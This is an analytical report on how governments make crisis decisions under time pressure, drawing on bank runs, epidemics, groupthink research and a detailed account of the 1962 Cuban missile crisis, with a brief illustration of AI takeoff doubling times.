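# How governments make high-stakes decisions in days: lessons from past crises for an AI emergency

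## What makes a government decision a crisis decision

A crisis decision is a choice that a government makes under serious threat, with little time and much uncertainty. Such choices are rare, but they include some of the most serious actions modern states take, such as closing every bank in a country, blockading an island, or ordering a whole population to stay at home. Ordinary government is slow partly on purpose. Departments draft papers, lawyers and finance ministries comment, legislatures debate, and the delay gives people time to catch mistakes. In a crisis, there may not be time for all these steps, so officials skip some. Researchers study which steps officials skip, what they rely on instead, and how well the resulting decisions hold up. Past crises also matter for future emergencies, including one that very rapid progress in artificial intelligence (AI) might cause.

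### Threat, time and surprise

The best-known definition comes from the American political scientist Charles Hermann. In *International Crisis as a Situational Variable* (1969), he defined a crisis as a situation that threatens high-priority goals, restricts the time for a response "before the decision is transformed", and surprises the people who have to decide. Their perceptions count most, because officials act on the situation they believe they are in. But Hermann thought an outsider could also measure these conditions, for instance by checking how often similar events had happened before and whether anybody had planned for them.

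Hermann drew the three conditions as the axes of a cube, and changing one at a time shows what each contributes. When officials have more time, they can search for new ideas. In February 1947 Britain surprised Washington with the news that it would stop supporting Greece from the start of April, and fifteen weeks of work followed, culminating in the Marshall Plan. When the event is not a surprise but time is still short, officials tend to use a contingency plan they already have. By early April 1948 General Clay, the American commander in Germany, had proposed an airlift to Berlin in case the Soviet Union cut off access by land. When Soviet forces began to stop traffic on 24 June, he called for flights to begin the next day. Hermann expected such "reflexive" decisions to be even faster than crisis decisions, and less open to alternatives. He offered these ideas as hypotheses for others to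 test.

Researchers later stopped treating surprise as a necessary condition. In a 1979 article reprinted in *Crisis Management* (Boin, 2008), Michael Brecher, another political scientist, explained why. The Soviet challenge over Berlin in 1961 did not surprise the American government, and Egypt's closing of the Straits of Tiran in 1967 did not surprise the Israeli government, yet in both cases the threat put leaders under stress and changed how they decided. Hermann's own simulation experiments supported this view, since threat and short time tended to occur together, while surprise had no significant relation to either. By 1977 Hermann agreed that a crisis need not be a surprise, and *Crises in World Politics* (1982) records that an article he co-wrote in 1980 dropped the condition.

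Not everyone accepted Brecher's argument that a crisis need not be a surprise. *The Political Economy of Crisis Management* (2004) still treats a crisis as typically a complete surprise. Margaret Hermann and Dayton (2014), in *Transboundary Crises through the Eyes of Policymakers*, found across 81 cases that the urgency and surprise policymakers perceived helped shape how they made decisions. That finding is compatible with Brecher's argument, because surprise can change how people decide even if some crises don't involve it.

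Brecher also replaced "short" time with "finite" time. The Berlin crisis of 1961 lasted three months, but leaders felt pressure because they knew they could not put off the choice forever. His other main change was to require a high perceived probability of war, which suits the study of international conflict but excludes bank panics and epidemics. *The Crisis Approach* (Boin and 't Hart, 2007) uses a wider definition that is more helpful for those events, based on threat, urgency and uncertainty. Uncertainty largely takes the place of surprise in Hermann's definition. Officials may see an epidemic coming for weeks and still not know how many people already carry the virus, or which measures will slow it.

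### The decision window and what closes it

Hermann's phrase about a decision being "transformed" implies that a decision has a window, which opens when officials recognise that they must choose and closes when events force the choice or make it pointless. In the Korean crisis of 1950, President Truman first met his advisers on the evening of Sunday 25 June and committed ground troops early on Friday 30 June. His advisers believed that if he waited much longer, North Korea would control the whole peninsula and no South Korean army would be left to help.

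In Korea, an adversary's action set the deadline. The same was true in the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, when American officials wanted to act before the Soviet missiles were ready to fire. A government in this position has to estimate the deadline from intelligence, and its opponent can bring that deadline forward.

If a large bank is failing on a Friday, officials and everyone they are negotiating with know exactly when markets will open after the weekend. A fixed deadline helps officials organise their work, but they also have to decide by then, even if they haven't found out everything they need to know.

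The time limit on a decision is hardest to see when the problem makes itself worse, as an epidemic or a rush of withdrawals does. Often no single event marks the end of that time. Each day of delay makes the available options a little worse, until the mild ones no longer work.

In the article that Boin reprints, Brecher compares the time available with the time a problem needs. Two days are ample for a problem that takes one day to resolve, but far too short for one that takes four. A weekend may therefore be plenty of time for a finance ministry with a plan and a clear legal power, but very little for one that must first find out whether it has the power.

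### Bank runs, doubling times and AI takeoff

Most banks promise depositors their money on demand but lend much of it out for years. As a result, a bank run, or rush of withdrawals, can close even a sound bank. Suppose a bank owes its depositors $100 million and holds $10 million in cash and $95 million in good loans. It is solvent because its assets exceed its debts by $5 million. Now depositors ask for $40 million in a day. The bank pays out its cash and must raise another $30 million by selling loans in a hurry, at perhaps 75 cents on the dollar, so it has to sell $40 million of them. That leaves it with $55 million in loans and $60 million in deposits, and the rush has made it insolvent. Every depositor who foresees this has a reason to withdraw before the others.

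A lender of last resort, a central bank that lends to banks against collateral when nobody else will, can break the chain. If it lends our bank the $30 million and takes the bank's loans as security, the bank can repay as its own borrowers repay, without selling anything at a loss. This works for a bank that is only short of cash. If the bank is insolvent, meaning its assets were worth less than its debts before any run started, a loan mainly lets the quickest depositors withdraw all their money and leaves a larger loss for the rest. Officials in a banking crisis have to tell the two kinds of bank apart, often within hours and without knowing what the banks' loans are worth. In 1933 the American government closed every bank first and sorted them afterwards. *Bank Holiday of 1933*, by Robert Jabaily, describes the three classes it used, from solvent banks that could reopen quickly to insolvent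 ones that would never reopen.

How long a government can wait to act in an epidemic depends on how fast cases grow. If each infected person infects more than one other, cases grow by a constant factor in each period, and the pace can be measured by the doubling time, the number of days cases take to double. With a doubling time of *T* days, cases after *t* days are 2^(*t*/*T*) times their starting level. If hospitals can cope with eight times today's patients, which is three doublings, they fill in 15 days when the doubling time is five days and in nine days when it is three. A week's delay multiplies cases by about 2.6 at the slower pace and by about 5 at the faster.

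A change in an epidemic's estimated doubling time can overturn advice. The blog post *Vallance vs Vallance vs SAGE* (2023) quotes 2020 testimony from Patrick Vallance, then the British government's chief scientific adviser. He said that when modellers saw in mid-March that the doubling time had fallen to three days, the Scientific Advisory Group for Emergencies (SAGE) advised the government to introduce the remaining measures as soon as possible. The post questions Vallance's chronology but agrees that the estimate was critical.

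An AI takeoff is a period in which AI capability grows very fast, largely because AI systems do the research that improves AI. The doubling time might itself shrink during a takeoff, since each generation of systems would speed up work on the next. Ten doublings at a steady twelve months each take ten years. If the first took twelve months and each later one took half as long as the one before, all ten would take just under two years. This is only an illustration, because shortages of computer chips or experiments that take a fixed time to run could keep the doubling time from falling that far.

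### Six cases side by side

The table sets out one central choice from each of six crises.

| Year | Choice faced | What set the deadline | Time available | Decision taken |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1933 | Whether to close all American banks | Withdrawals and a drain of gold, with banks due to open on Monday | Five days from the New York Federal Reserve's warning; 36 hours from Roosevelt's oath | National bank holiday, proclaimed at 1 a.m. on 6 March |
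| 1962 | How to get Soviet missiles out of Cuba | The missiles becoming ready to fire | About a week | Partial naval blockade, which the government named a quarantine |
| 2001 | How to stop further attacks with hijacked airliners | Aircraft already on their way to targets | Minutes | Grounding of civil flights; permission to shoot down hijacked aircraft, given after the last had crashed |
| 2008 | Whether to rescue Lehman Brothers, an investment bank | Markets opening after the weekend | One weekend | No public rescue; Lehman filed for bankruptcy on Monday 15 September |
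| 2020 | Whether to impose a lockdown in the United Kingdom | Growth of infections towards the limits of hospitals | Ten days from 13 March, when the scale had become clear | Advisory measures on 16 March, compulsory lockdown from 23 March |
| 2023 | Whether to protect uninsured deposits at Silicon Valley Bank | Banks and markets opening on Monday | One weekend | Protection of all deposits there and at Signature Bank, and a new loan scheme for other banks |

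The "Time available" column depends the most on judgement. For 2008 and 2023, one can read it off a calendar. For Britain in 2020, it depends entirely on when one thinks the government should have recognised the danger, and a critic could reasonably put the start weeks earlier.

### A fast decision, a good decision and a late start

A decision's speed is how long it took, and its quality is whether it was sensible given what officials knew or could have found out. A decision can easily have one without the other. When an American U-2 spy plane went missing over the Soviet Union on 1 May 1960, officials quickly issued a cover story they had prepared for such a loss. According to Hermann, the story relied on the assumption that the Soviets would have no solid evidence of the plane's mission. The Soviets then proved that assumption wrong by producing the pilot.

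The Emergency Banking Act of 1933 worked better than its hurried passage suggested it would. According to Federal Reserve History's *Emergency Banking Act of 1933*, Congress received the bill and passed it within hours on 9 March, and many members had no chance to read it. Jabaily reports that within a week, banks with 90 per cent of the country's banking resources had reopened and deposits far exceeded withdrawals. But Treasury staff had prepared the legislation under Roosevelt's predecessor.

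Delay can also do damage before deliberation begins, because a government cannot start deciding until it recognizes the danger. If it notices late, it may already have lost most of its options, however fast it then works. Boin and 't Hart write that recognition lags because some threats stay invisible until the harm appears, people disagree about what they are seeing, and each new problem competes for attention with older urgent ones.

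Britain in early 2020 fits this description closely. The UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Module 2 Report 'In Brief' summary* blames limited testing, weak surveillance and misleading assurances about preparedness for the failure to see how far the virus had spread. The BBC reported that key advisers admitted underestimating the speed of transmission. In *Module 2 Report*, her statement as the inquiry's chair, Hallett calls February 2020 "a lost month". She accepts that ministers had no choice left by the time of the lockdown, but blames their own earlier failures for that. Based on modelling, she estimates that a lockdown one week sooner would have meant about 23,000 fewer deaths in England by 1 July.

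### How the cases were chosen

Six crises are a tiny share of those on record. Dean Rusk, the American secretary of state, counted 47 international political crises between 1961 and the middle of 1966 alone. *Crises in World Politics* tests its hypotheses on 185 cases from 1945 to 1962, and *A Study of Crisis*, by Brecher and Wilkenfeld, covers the years from 1918 to 1994. This report uses these six because each shows some part of crisis decision-making unusually well: a group deliberating in 1962, scientific estimates in 2020, orders travelling down a chain of command in 2001, a fixed deadline in 2008 and 2023, and prepared drafts in 1933. All six are also extensively documented.

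Choosing cases this way is convenient but biased. Famous crises tend to be dramatic, because a danger that an official spotted early and dealt with quietly seldom becomes famous. All six cases are American or British, so they come from rich states with strong central banks, professional armed forces and courts that governments expect to obey. Hermann's complaint about single case histories also applies here. Each author records different things, so comparisons between cases can mislead. Asking the same questions of every case helps a little, but it cannot recover facts that nobody wrote down.

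Survivorship is the more serious bias, because the state came through all six crises, including those its leaders handled badly. A habit common to all six, such as leaving the choice to a small inner circle, may have helped, or may have done harm that the state survived. Without cases of collapse, there is no way to tell. Brecher pointed out that in much of Asia, Africa and Latin America crises often begin at home, with strikes, riots or attempted coups. One of his examples was the 1973 assault that brought down Salvador Allende's government in Chile.

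## What research finds about time pressure and group decisions

Six crises are too few to show which habits help a government decide well in a hurry. Psychologists have studied time pressure by giving some people less time than others and comparing their choices. They find that hurried people use less information and make more mistakes. Political scientists have scored dozens of past decisions on a common scale and checked whether better-run decisions had better outcomes. In their comparisons, how a group worked mattered more than how little time it had.

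### What people do when time runs short

People under time pressure tend to consider less information, work faster, or both. *The effects of time pressure on managerial decision making* (Maule and Summers, 2016) reviews the laboratory work and calls these habits filtering and acceleration. People also switch to simpler rules. They may pick the option that is best on the feature they care about most, instead of weighing every option on all its merits. That can be sensible, because it is better to know something about several good options when time runs out than everything about one or two.

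Dror, Busemeyer and Basola (1999), in *Decision making under time pressure*, tested a type of model that explains why faster decisions are less accurate. In these models, a person collects noisy evidence until it favours one option by a certain margin, and under time pressure people accept a smaller margin. In the simplest version, with evidence of strength *v*, noise of size *σ* and a margin of *a*, the chance of picking the better option is 1/(1 + e^(−2*va*/*σ*²)) and the average time needed is (*a*/*v*) tanh(*va*/*σ*²). With all three set to 1, the person is right 88 per cent of the time. Halving the margin cuts the average time by about 70 per cent but lowers accuracy to 73 per cent.

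In the experiment, participants in a hurry became more cautious when the risk was low and bolder when it was high. A smaller margin would produce this pattern because it makes choices more random. People would more often pass up safe bets they would normally take and accept some bad ones they would normally refuse.

Time pressure also limits how much people gain from good information. *How searching under time pressure impacts clinical decision making* describes a test in which participants answered 16 medical questions, first unaided and then with a system for searching the medical literature. The search system raised their score from 36 to 65 per cent under low time pressure, but only from 31 to 41 per cent under high time pressure.

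The evidence is less consistent on what hurried people filter out. In 1974 Peter Wright found that they gave more weight to negative information. Ben-Zur and Breznitz, in *The effect of time pressure on risky choice behavior* (1981), found something similar with gambles. People in a hurry spent longer looking at how much they might lose and how likely that was, while people with more time looked at what they might win. But a 1990 experiment found a bias towards positive information. Maule and Summers reconcile these results by suggesting that people keep whatever information matters most for the task, good or bad. This is plausible, but it makes it hard to predict what a hurried official will overlook.

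Time pressure sometimes makes people take more risks and sometimes fewer. Belli, Carrillat and colleagues (2024), in *How Does Time Pressure Influence Risk Preferences?*, pooled 213 results from 83 papers and 65,574 people. Time pressure increased risk taking in 38.5 per cent of the results and reduced it in the other 61.5 per cent. The effect depended a lot on the experiment's design, including whether people learned about a risk from a description or from experience, and whether the experimenter described the outcome as a gain or a loss.

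*How Time Pressure Amplifies Framing Effects in Risky Decision-Making* (Gong, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested how wording affects choices made under time pressure. In one trial, for example, students started with 60 yuan and chose between a gamble and a sure 15 yuan, described either as keeping 15 or as losing 45. With no time limit, the 26 students in the analysis gambled in 36 per cent of the "keep" trials and 49 per cent of the "lose" trials. With one second to answer, they gambled in 11 and 85 per cent. The effect is very large, but I would not rely on it much, because in a second experiment, with 24 students, it depended on which option appeared first. The two experiments in *Tempus Fugit* also conflict with this result, since time pressure there made people more averse to risk when they faced losses.

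A result about defaults may matter more for governments. *The Limits of Defaults* (2021) reports four experiments, one with a nationally representative sample, and a meta-analysis that added four pilot studies. People were more likely to accept the default when they decided quickly, and it had little or no advantage when they took longer. If committees behave the same way, whoever writes the first draft, and so sets the default, has more influence as the deadline approaches.

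### Fatigue, stress and threat rigidity

Officials in a crisis often work through the night. *Examining the Effects of Sleep Deprivation on Decision-Making* (Agyapong-Opoku, Agyapong-Opoku and Agyapong, 2025) reviewed 25 studies with 2,276 participants. Sixteen linked lost sleep to worse decisions, and six found no significant effect. In two studies, several nights of short sleep did more harm than one night without sleep, which is worrying for crises that last a week or more.

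In *Sleep deprivation alters utilization of negative feedback in risky decision-making*, Xu, Wang and colleagues (2024) kept 37 male students awake for 36 hours. The students took more risks and made worse use of negative feedback, though they still used positive feedback well. Many of the changes appeared after 15 or 20 hours. A tired team that reacted the same way might be slow to drop a failing measure.

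Short bursts of stress seem to do less harm. *Acute stress does not affect risky monetary decision-making* (Sokol-Hessner, Raio and colleagues, 2016) found that a standard stress test using painfully cold water did not change how its 120 participants gambled. *No effects of acute stress on monetary delay discounting* (Forbes, Nitschke and colleagues, 2024) pooled earlier experiments and found that stress did not make people favour immediate rewards. However, the stress of a cold-water test is very different from the fear of a nuclear war.

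In 1981 Barry Staw, Lance Sandelands and Jane Dutton proposed that people, groups and organisations all show "threat rigidity": under threat they take in less information, move control towards the top and fall back on what they know best. This helps when the threat is familiar and the usual response still works, but does harm when the situation is new. The cover story American officials issued after losing a U-2 in 1960 fits the harmful version. Staw and his colleagues based their argument on a synthesis of earlier research, so threat rigidity is better treated as a hypothesis than as an effect of known size.

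### Groupthink and what causes it

The most famous theory of bad group decisions comes from the psychologist Irving Janis. In 1972 he argued that members of a close-knit group can want agreement so much that they stop examining their plans critically, which he called groupthink. *Alive and Well after 25 Years* (Esser, 1998) describes the cases Janis started from. Four ended badly: the failure to prepare for an attack on Pearl Harbor, the decision to cross into North Korea in 1950, the Bay of Pigs invasion of Cuba, and the escalation in Vietnam. Two were examples of good process, the Marshall Plan and the deliberations of the ExComm, the group that advised President Kennedy in the Cuban missile crisis.

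Janis named four causes at first: a cohesive group, isolation from outside views, a leader who pushes a favourite option, and the lack of an orderly procedure. He later added members with similar outlooks, stress from an outside threat, and low self-esteem, for instance after a recent failure. He also listed eight symptoms:

- members feel invulnerable
- they explain away warnings
- they take their own morality for granted
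- they hold crude stereotypes of their opponents
- they keep their doubts to themselves
- they believe that everyone agrees
- they put pressure on anyone who dissents
- some of them act as "mindguards", who shield the group from unwelcome information

Janis chose cases that he already knew had ended well or badly, so they could suggest his theory but not test it. Esser reviews eleven laboratory studies that tried to test it. In most of them, cohesion, which Janis considered the most important cause of groupthink, had little or no effect. A separate meta-analysis of nine studies found no overall link between cohesion and the quality of decisions.

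The evidence on leaders is stronger. In a 1985 experiment by Carrie Leana, groups with directive leaders proposed and discussed fewer solutions. They tended to go along with a solution the leader announced early, even though their members privately agreed with it less than members of other groups agreed with their own groups' solutions. A president who opens a meeting by stating a preference may therefore mistake silence for support.

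There is less support for time pressure as a cause of groupthink. After studying the launch of the space shuttle Challenger, Gregory Moorhead and colleagues argued that groupthink theory should give time pressure a larger role. But two comparisons of several historical decisions, by Clark McCauley in 1989 and Philip Tetlock and colleagues in 1992, found that time pressure and similar circumstances did not predict groupthink.

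### Scoring past crises

Herek, Janis and Huth (1987), in *Decision Making during International Crises*, tested whether better decision-making goes with better outcomes. They checked how American presidents had handled 19 crises since the Second World War for seven faults, such as considering too few alternatives, searching poorly for information and ignoring the risks of the preferred option. Outside experts rated how each crisis had turned out for American interests and for the level of international conflict. Crises handled with more faults tended to end worse on both measures.

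That is what one would expect if good process helps, but a very hard crisis might also cause both a confused process and a bad result. Historians who know that a decision failed may look harder for mistakes in how leaders made it.

Welch (1989), in *Crisis Decision Making Reconsidered*, examined the Cuban missile crisis, the best documented of the 19 cases, and argued that the sources behind its score were incomplete in light of newer evidence. He also objected to the study's criteria and conclusions. Herek, Janis and Huth (1989) replied in the same issue of the journal with *Quality of U.S. Decision Making during the Cuban Missile Crisis*.

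Even if Welch was right, one wrong score among 19 would probably not overturn the result. But the error would be in the case with the best records, which is more troubling because the other 18 scores rest on less complete records.

A 1992 study by Tetlock and colleagues, which Esser calls the most rigorous study of historical cases, used a Q-sort, in which a reader sorts a fixed set of descriptions by how well each one fits a group. The researchers applied it to historians' accounts of ten decisions and compared the results with ideal patterns of groupthink and of careful deliberation. The results agreed with Janis's classification of all seven cases he had analysed by 1982. The British policy of appeasing Nazi Germany also matched groupthink. President Carter's attempt to rescue the American hostages in Iran did not, although the mission failed, so a fairly careful group can still end up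 with a disaster.

Tetlock's team also traced the causes of groupthink symptoms, and found strong links to faults in the organisation's structure and procedures but weak links to group cohesion and the pressure of the situation. But a Q-sort of this kind measures what historians wrote, so its agreement with Janis is weaker evidence than it seems if those historians had absorbed his view of a case.

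The political scientists Mark Schafer and Scott Crichlow reached a similar conclusion with different cases. In *Antecedents of groupthink* (1996), they found that faulty decisions were associated with leaders who weren't impartial, a lack of methodical procedures, closed minds, pressure to conform and a group's inflated view of itself. They found no such link with group members' similar backgrounds or a recent failure. In *The process-outcome connection in foreign policy decision making* (2002), they studied 31 decisions from 1975 to 1993 and had 21 foreign policy experts rate the outcomes. Stress and short time made very little difference to the outcomes or to how well groups handled information, but the outcomes were related to both the group's structure and its handling of information. Herek and colleagues' cases ended in 1973, so this sample provides a separate check on their finding.

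Their later book, *Groupthink Versus High-Quality Decision Making in International Relations*, extended the work to 39 cases. According to a review by Fulton (2010), only one of its 11 measures of the situation was statistically significant. The book examines 37 variables, which is a lot for 39 cases. If none of them mattered and the researchers tested each one once at the usual 5 per cent level, about two would still look significant by chance. Fulton also points out that the model leaves out how the other side made its decisions, which affects how a crisis ends.

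*Decision-Making in U.S. Foreign Policy Crises* (2022), a larger and more recent study, avoids part of the selection problem by using every American case in Brecher and Wilkenfeld's International Crisis Behavior data. It finds that leaders' traits and the structure of their advisory groups helped shape how much violence the United States used, even after allowing for the balance of power and the setting of the conflict. This strengthens the case that advisory groups matter, but it doesn't show which decisions were good, since using less violence is not always better.

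### Getting people to disagree

To improve group decisions, Janis recommended that leaders hold back their own views at the start, stay away from some meetings, split the group into smaller ones that work separately, and ask a devil's advocate to argue against the favoured plan. In 1972, the political scientist Alexander George proposed a more formal system, which he called multiple advocacy. Advisers with different views argue their cases in front of the president, while a neutral manager makes sure that each side has the staff and information it needs. One of George's conditions for the system to work was enough time for debate, which may be missing in a crisis.

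None of the eleven laboratory studies in Esser's review directly tested subgroups or an absent leader. The experiments on directive leaders give some indirect support for having the leader absent, because an absent leader can't steer the discussion.

The evidence on devil's advocates is stronger, but not very encouraging. In *Productive conflict in group decision making* (2002), Schulz-Hardt and colleagues put 201 employees and managers into groups of three. In some groups everyone preferred the same option beforehand, and in others one member disagreed. Some groups also used a devil's advocate. Real disagreement did more than the devil's advocate to stop groups from looking mainly for information that supported their favourite. One explanation is that people can dismiss an objection when they know the speaker was told to make it.

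The experiment measured which information people looked for, and a more balanced search does not guarantee a better decision. Still, it suggests that a leader should first find out who actually disagrees and invite that person, and appoint a devil's advocate only if nobody disagrees.

Making people answer for a decision may also help. In a 1991 experiment that Esser describes, Marceline Kroon and colleagues told some groups that they would be accountable. Those groups' members found it harder to agree, shared influence more evenly and made less risky decisions. A follow-up found similar effects for men but not for women. Yet Marlene Turner and colleagues found in 1992 that cohesive groups under threat decided better when they had an excuse for possible failure. Perhaps people decide better when they know they must explain their reasoning, but worse when they fear humiliation if things go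 wrong, though neither experiment settles this.

### Fast firms and slow governments

Kathleen Eisenhardt's 1989 study of eight American microcomputer firms suggests that more options and more argument need not slow a decision. The firms that made major decisions quickly used more information than the slow ones and considered more alternatives at once. Their chief executives relied on one or two experienced advisers. When the team couldn't agree, the chief executive and the manager most directly involved made the choice. The fast firms also performed better.

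Comparing several options side by side can save time because it makes their strengths and weaknesses easier to see, and because the team already has a fallback if its first choice fails. A team that considers one option at a time has to start again whenever it rejects one.

I think this part of the finding could carry over to governments, since it concerns how people compare options. The rest is more doubtful. "Fast" in Eisenhardt's study meant a few months, and a government in a crisis may have two days. The executives she studied worked together constantly and followed their firms' figures closely, whereas a crisis group may include people who have never worked together and who lack basic facts. A minister may also need legal advice on each option before knowing whether it is available. With only eight firms, it is also hard to rule out that the better-run ones did everything better, including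 deciding quickly.

### What students and small samples leave unproved

Most of the laboratory results come from strangers or students who don't have to live with their decisions. Experienced people may cope differently. Maule and Summers asked 220 professionals, most of them managers or directors, about a recent decision they had made in a hurry. They most often responded by working longer and filtering information, and least often by trying to ignore or change the deadline. They also delegated some of the work. Laboratory experiments usually rule out working longer or getting help, but a government would do both at once. However, the professionals were recalling choices such as whom to hire or how much to bid, and they were judging their own performance.

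*Risk, time pressure, and selection effects* warns that experiments can mislead when slow responders drop out of the data, and when people in real life choose whether to work under pressure. Gong and colleagues, for example, excluded ten of their 60 participants, some for missing too many deadlines. Someone who rises to run a finance ministry may be unusually good at making quick decisions or just unusually willing to make them.

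The historical studies involve real leaders, but there are few cases and most of them are American. With 31 cases, a simple correlation has to reach about 0.36 to be statistically significant by the usual test, so Schafer and Crichlow had little chance of detecting a modest effect of time pressure on outcomes. Their result is good evidence that a short deadline doesn't doom a decision, but much weaker evidence that an extra day would make no difference.

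## How a small group chose a blockade over an air strike in 1962

On 14 October 1962 an American U-2 spy plane photographed Soviet missile sites in Cuba. President Kennedy learned of them on 16 October and called together the advisers who became known as the ExComm. That day nearly all of them expected to bomb the sites. Six days later Kennedy announced a quarantine, a naval blockade that applied only to military hardware, and on 28 October the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, agreed to withdraw the missiles. Irving Janis, the theorist of groupthink, cited the ExComm as a model of careful discussion. But Kennedy had secretly taped many of its meetings, and the tapes have changed historians' view of who argued for what and how much the group decided.

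### The first day

The Joint Chiefs of Staff, who headed the armed services, met at ten that morning, before the ExComm did. According to the Office of the Historian's *Notes from transcripts of JCS meeting, October 16*, they agreed that the United States had to remove the missiles by force. They had just heard that an all-out effort could make the missiles operational within 24 hours.

The ExComm first met at 11:50. The talk quickly turned to an air strike, according to Elizabeth Cohn's chapter in *The Cuban Missile Crisis Revisited* (Nathan, 1992). Robert McNamara, the secretary of defence, wanted any strike to come before the missiles were operational, and to hit airfields, aircraft and possible nuclear stores as well as the missiles. General Maxwell Taylor, who chaired the Joint Chiefs, mentioned a blockade, but only as a way to keep out new weapons after the bombing. He also warned that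 one raid would not be enough and the bombing would have to continue, according to the Office of the Historian's *Memorandum for the record, October 16*. Kennedy summed up the options as a strike on the missiles, a wider strike and an invasion, and said they would do at least the first. McGeorge Bundy, his national security adviser, then asked whether they had definitely decided against a political approach.

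Naftali and Zelikow's *Meeting on the Cuban Missile Crisis on 16 October 1962* explains that the Pentagon left to study a quick air strike, while the State Department left to study how to act without surprising America's allies. That evening McNamara laid out three courses: diplomacy, a blockade or military action. Until then, nobody had presented a blockade as an alternative to bombing.

McNamara also called the missiles a domestic political problem rather than a military one. Bernstein notes in *Reconsidering the Perilous Cuban Missile Crisis 50 Years Later* that Kennedy and Bundy agreed the missiles did not really increase the military threat. But Kennedy had said publicly that he would not accept such weapons in Cuba, and he told the group, "Last month I should have said we don't care."

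### What six days of secrecy made possible

If Kennedy had needed to choose on 16 October, he would probably have ordered an air strike. He had more time because neither the Soviets nor the American public knew he had discovered the missiles in Cuba, and he kept to his announced schedule while his advisers worked.

Several of the advisers changed their minds. The political scientist Graham Allison, whom Cohn cites, saw 17 October as the turning point. On that day McNamara, the speechwriter Theodore Sorensen and Attorney General Robert Kennedy, the president's brother, came to support a blockade. By one account, eleven members voted for a blockade and six for a strike on the evening of 18 October, but the majority began to break up when the president questioned them.

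On 19 October the members split into two working groups, one for each option, much as Janis would later recommend. Sorensen later wrote that the delay let them think the blockade through much more thoroughly. But the two options did not get equal treatment. Sorensen left that day to draft a speech announcing a blockade, nobody objected, and he never drafted one announcing an air strike. If hurried committees tend to accept the default, as hurried individuals do in experiments, his draft gave the blockade an advantage.

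Waiting also risked leaving a strike too late, because McNamara had said it must come before the missiles were operational. *The Eleventh Hour of the Cuban Missile Crisis* (Welch and Blight, 1987) says that by 19 October the CIA was reporting that two of the three medium-range sites were already operational, although the ExComm was apparently confused about what the word meant.

The Americans had lost more time before the crisis began. An American U-2 strayed over Soviet territory on 30 August, and the Chinese shot down a Taiwanese one on 8 September (Morgan 2023, *The Cuban Missile Crisis at 60*). On 10 September, a small group under Bundy decided that flights over the middle of Cuba were too risky. The first missiles had arrived in Cuba the day before, and the flights stopped for five weeks. Morgan argues that finding the missiles earlier would have left more time for diplomacy.

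Kennedy could also have used the secrecy to approach Khrushchev privately. Charles Bohlen, a former ambassador to Moscow, urged this in a letter on 18 October, arguing that Kennedy could still turn to other measures if it failed. Bernstein finds no sign that anyone in the ExComm seriously pressed for it, and he thinks it is hard to explain why the group rejected it so easily. One plausible objection is that Khrushchev would have learned from a private message that the missiles had been discovered, and would have had time to finish the sites.

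### Why the air strike lost

The air force could not promise to destroy every missile. General Walter Sweeney, the head of Tactical Air Command, told Kennedy on 21 October that even a large strike would destroy only 90 to 95 per cent of them. The Soviets had sent 36 medium-range missiles, each with a one-megaton warhead. At that rate, a strike on all 36 would have left two to four.

But Kennedy saw Sweeney at 11:30, and Cohn reports that Kennedy had already given final approval to the blockade at ten that morning. So Sweeney's estimate may have reassured him, but it cannot have led to the decision. Taylor had already made a similar point on the first day, when he warned that the bombing would have to continue.

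An air strike would also have killed many Soviet soldiers, and Kennedy could not have taken it back. A blockade gave Khrushchev time to think and left Kennedy free to bomb or invade later. Intelligence also made the blockade look safer. According to JFK: The Last Speech's *Minutes of NSC 505th Meeting* (2026), McNamara told the 20 October meeting about an estimate that the Soviets would not use force to push their ships through.

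The blockade's weakness was that it could not remove missiles that had already arrived. The sociologist David Gibson studied the ExComm's conversations sentence by sentence and found, according to Morgan's summary, that nobody could make the case that a blockade alone would force Khrushchev to withdraw. Gibson argues that members agreed partly because they stopped discussing certain risks, such as having to bomb missiles that had become operational while the blockade was failing. If he is right, the group reached the safer option partly by leaving risks undiscussed, a habit that usually leads to bad decisions.

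### Two letters and a secret promise

By Friday 26 October the blockade had kept Soviet ships with suspect cargo away, but work on the missile sites went on. That day Khrushchev sent a rambling letter suggesting that he could withdraw the missiles if the United States promised not to invade Cuba. On Saturday another letter, which Moscow broadcast, also demanded that the United States remove its fifteen Jupiter nuclear missiles from Turkey.

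Morgan reports that scholars are now sure Khrushchev wrote both letters, though for years people believed his colleagues had written the tougher Saturday one. Between the two letters, he read a translated newspaper column by Walter Lippmann that proposed trading the American missiles in Turkey for the Soviet missiles in Cuba, and he decided he could ask for more.

On Saturday a U-2 strayed into Soviet airspace, and a Soviet missile crew in Cuba shot down another U-2, killing its pilot, Major Rudolph Anderson. Kennedy had earlier said he would answer a shootdown by attacking the missile battery responsible, but he held back because an attack would have killed Soviet soldiers just as Khrushchev was offering a deal. His advisers could not understand why Moscow would shoot down a plane while negotiating. Khrushchev had forbidden his forces to fire on U-2s, but a general in Cuba had approved the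 shot while his commander was away.

Most of the ExComm wanted to answer Khrushchev's Friday letter and leave the Jupiter missiles out of the deal, but Kennedy kept returning to the idea of trading them. He knew they were obsolete, and he thought Khrushchev would settle faster if he could present their removal as a win. In the formal reply, he offered only a promise not to invade Cuba. After the meeting, he told his brother Robert and a few others that he would also secretly promise to remove the Jupiters in four or five months. Robert Kennedy took the offer to the Soviet ambassador, Anatoly Dobrynin, and asked for an answer within a day. Khrushchev accepted on Sunday.

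According to Cohn, Kennedy also had a fallback that he never needed. The secretary of state, Dean Rusk, asked Andrew Cordier, a former United Nations official, to be ready to have the UN's acting secretary-general publicly propose the missile trade. As far as Rusk knew, only he, Kennedy and Cordier were aware of the plan.

The smaller circle let Kennedy make a concession that most of his advisers opposed, but the idea had come up earlier. At the meeting of 20 October, one speaker said that Washington would have to be prepared to withdraw its missiles from Turkey and Italy. Adlai Stevenson, the ambassador to the United Nations, proposed a trade that weekend. Others attacked him for it, but Kennedy privately praised his courage.

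The deal stayed secret for about 25 years. Bernstein writes that only about half of Kennedy's top advisers knew of it, and that Lyndon Johnson, the vice-president, did not. He wonders whether Johnson, as president, would have been more willing to negotiate over Vietnam if he had known that Kennedy won in Cuba partly by making a concession. That can't be tested, but other officials who studied the crisis in those years were certainly learning from a false account.

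### What the tapes changed

Much of that account came from Robert Kennedy's memoir, *Thirteen Days* (1969). He wrote that the general feeling at first was for an air strike, and that he passed his brother a note saying he now knew how Tojo felt when planning Pearl Harbor. The memoir established him as a voice for restraint. *Robert Kennedy and the Cuban Missile Crisis* (2007) notes that this heroic picture still appeared throughout the literature.

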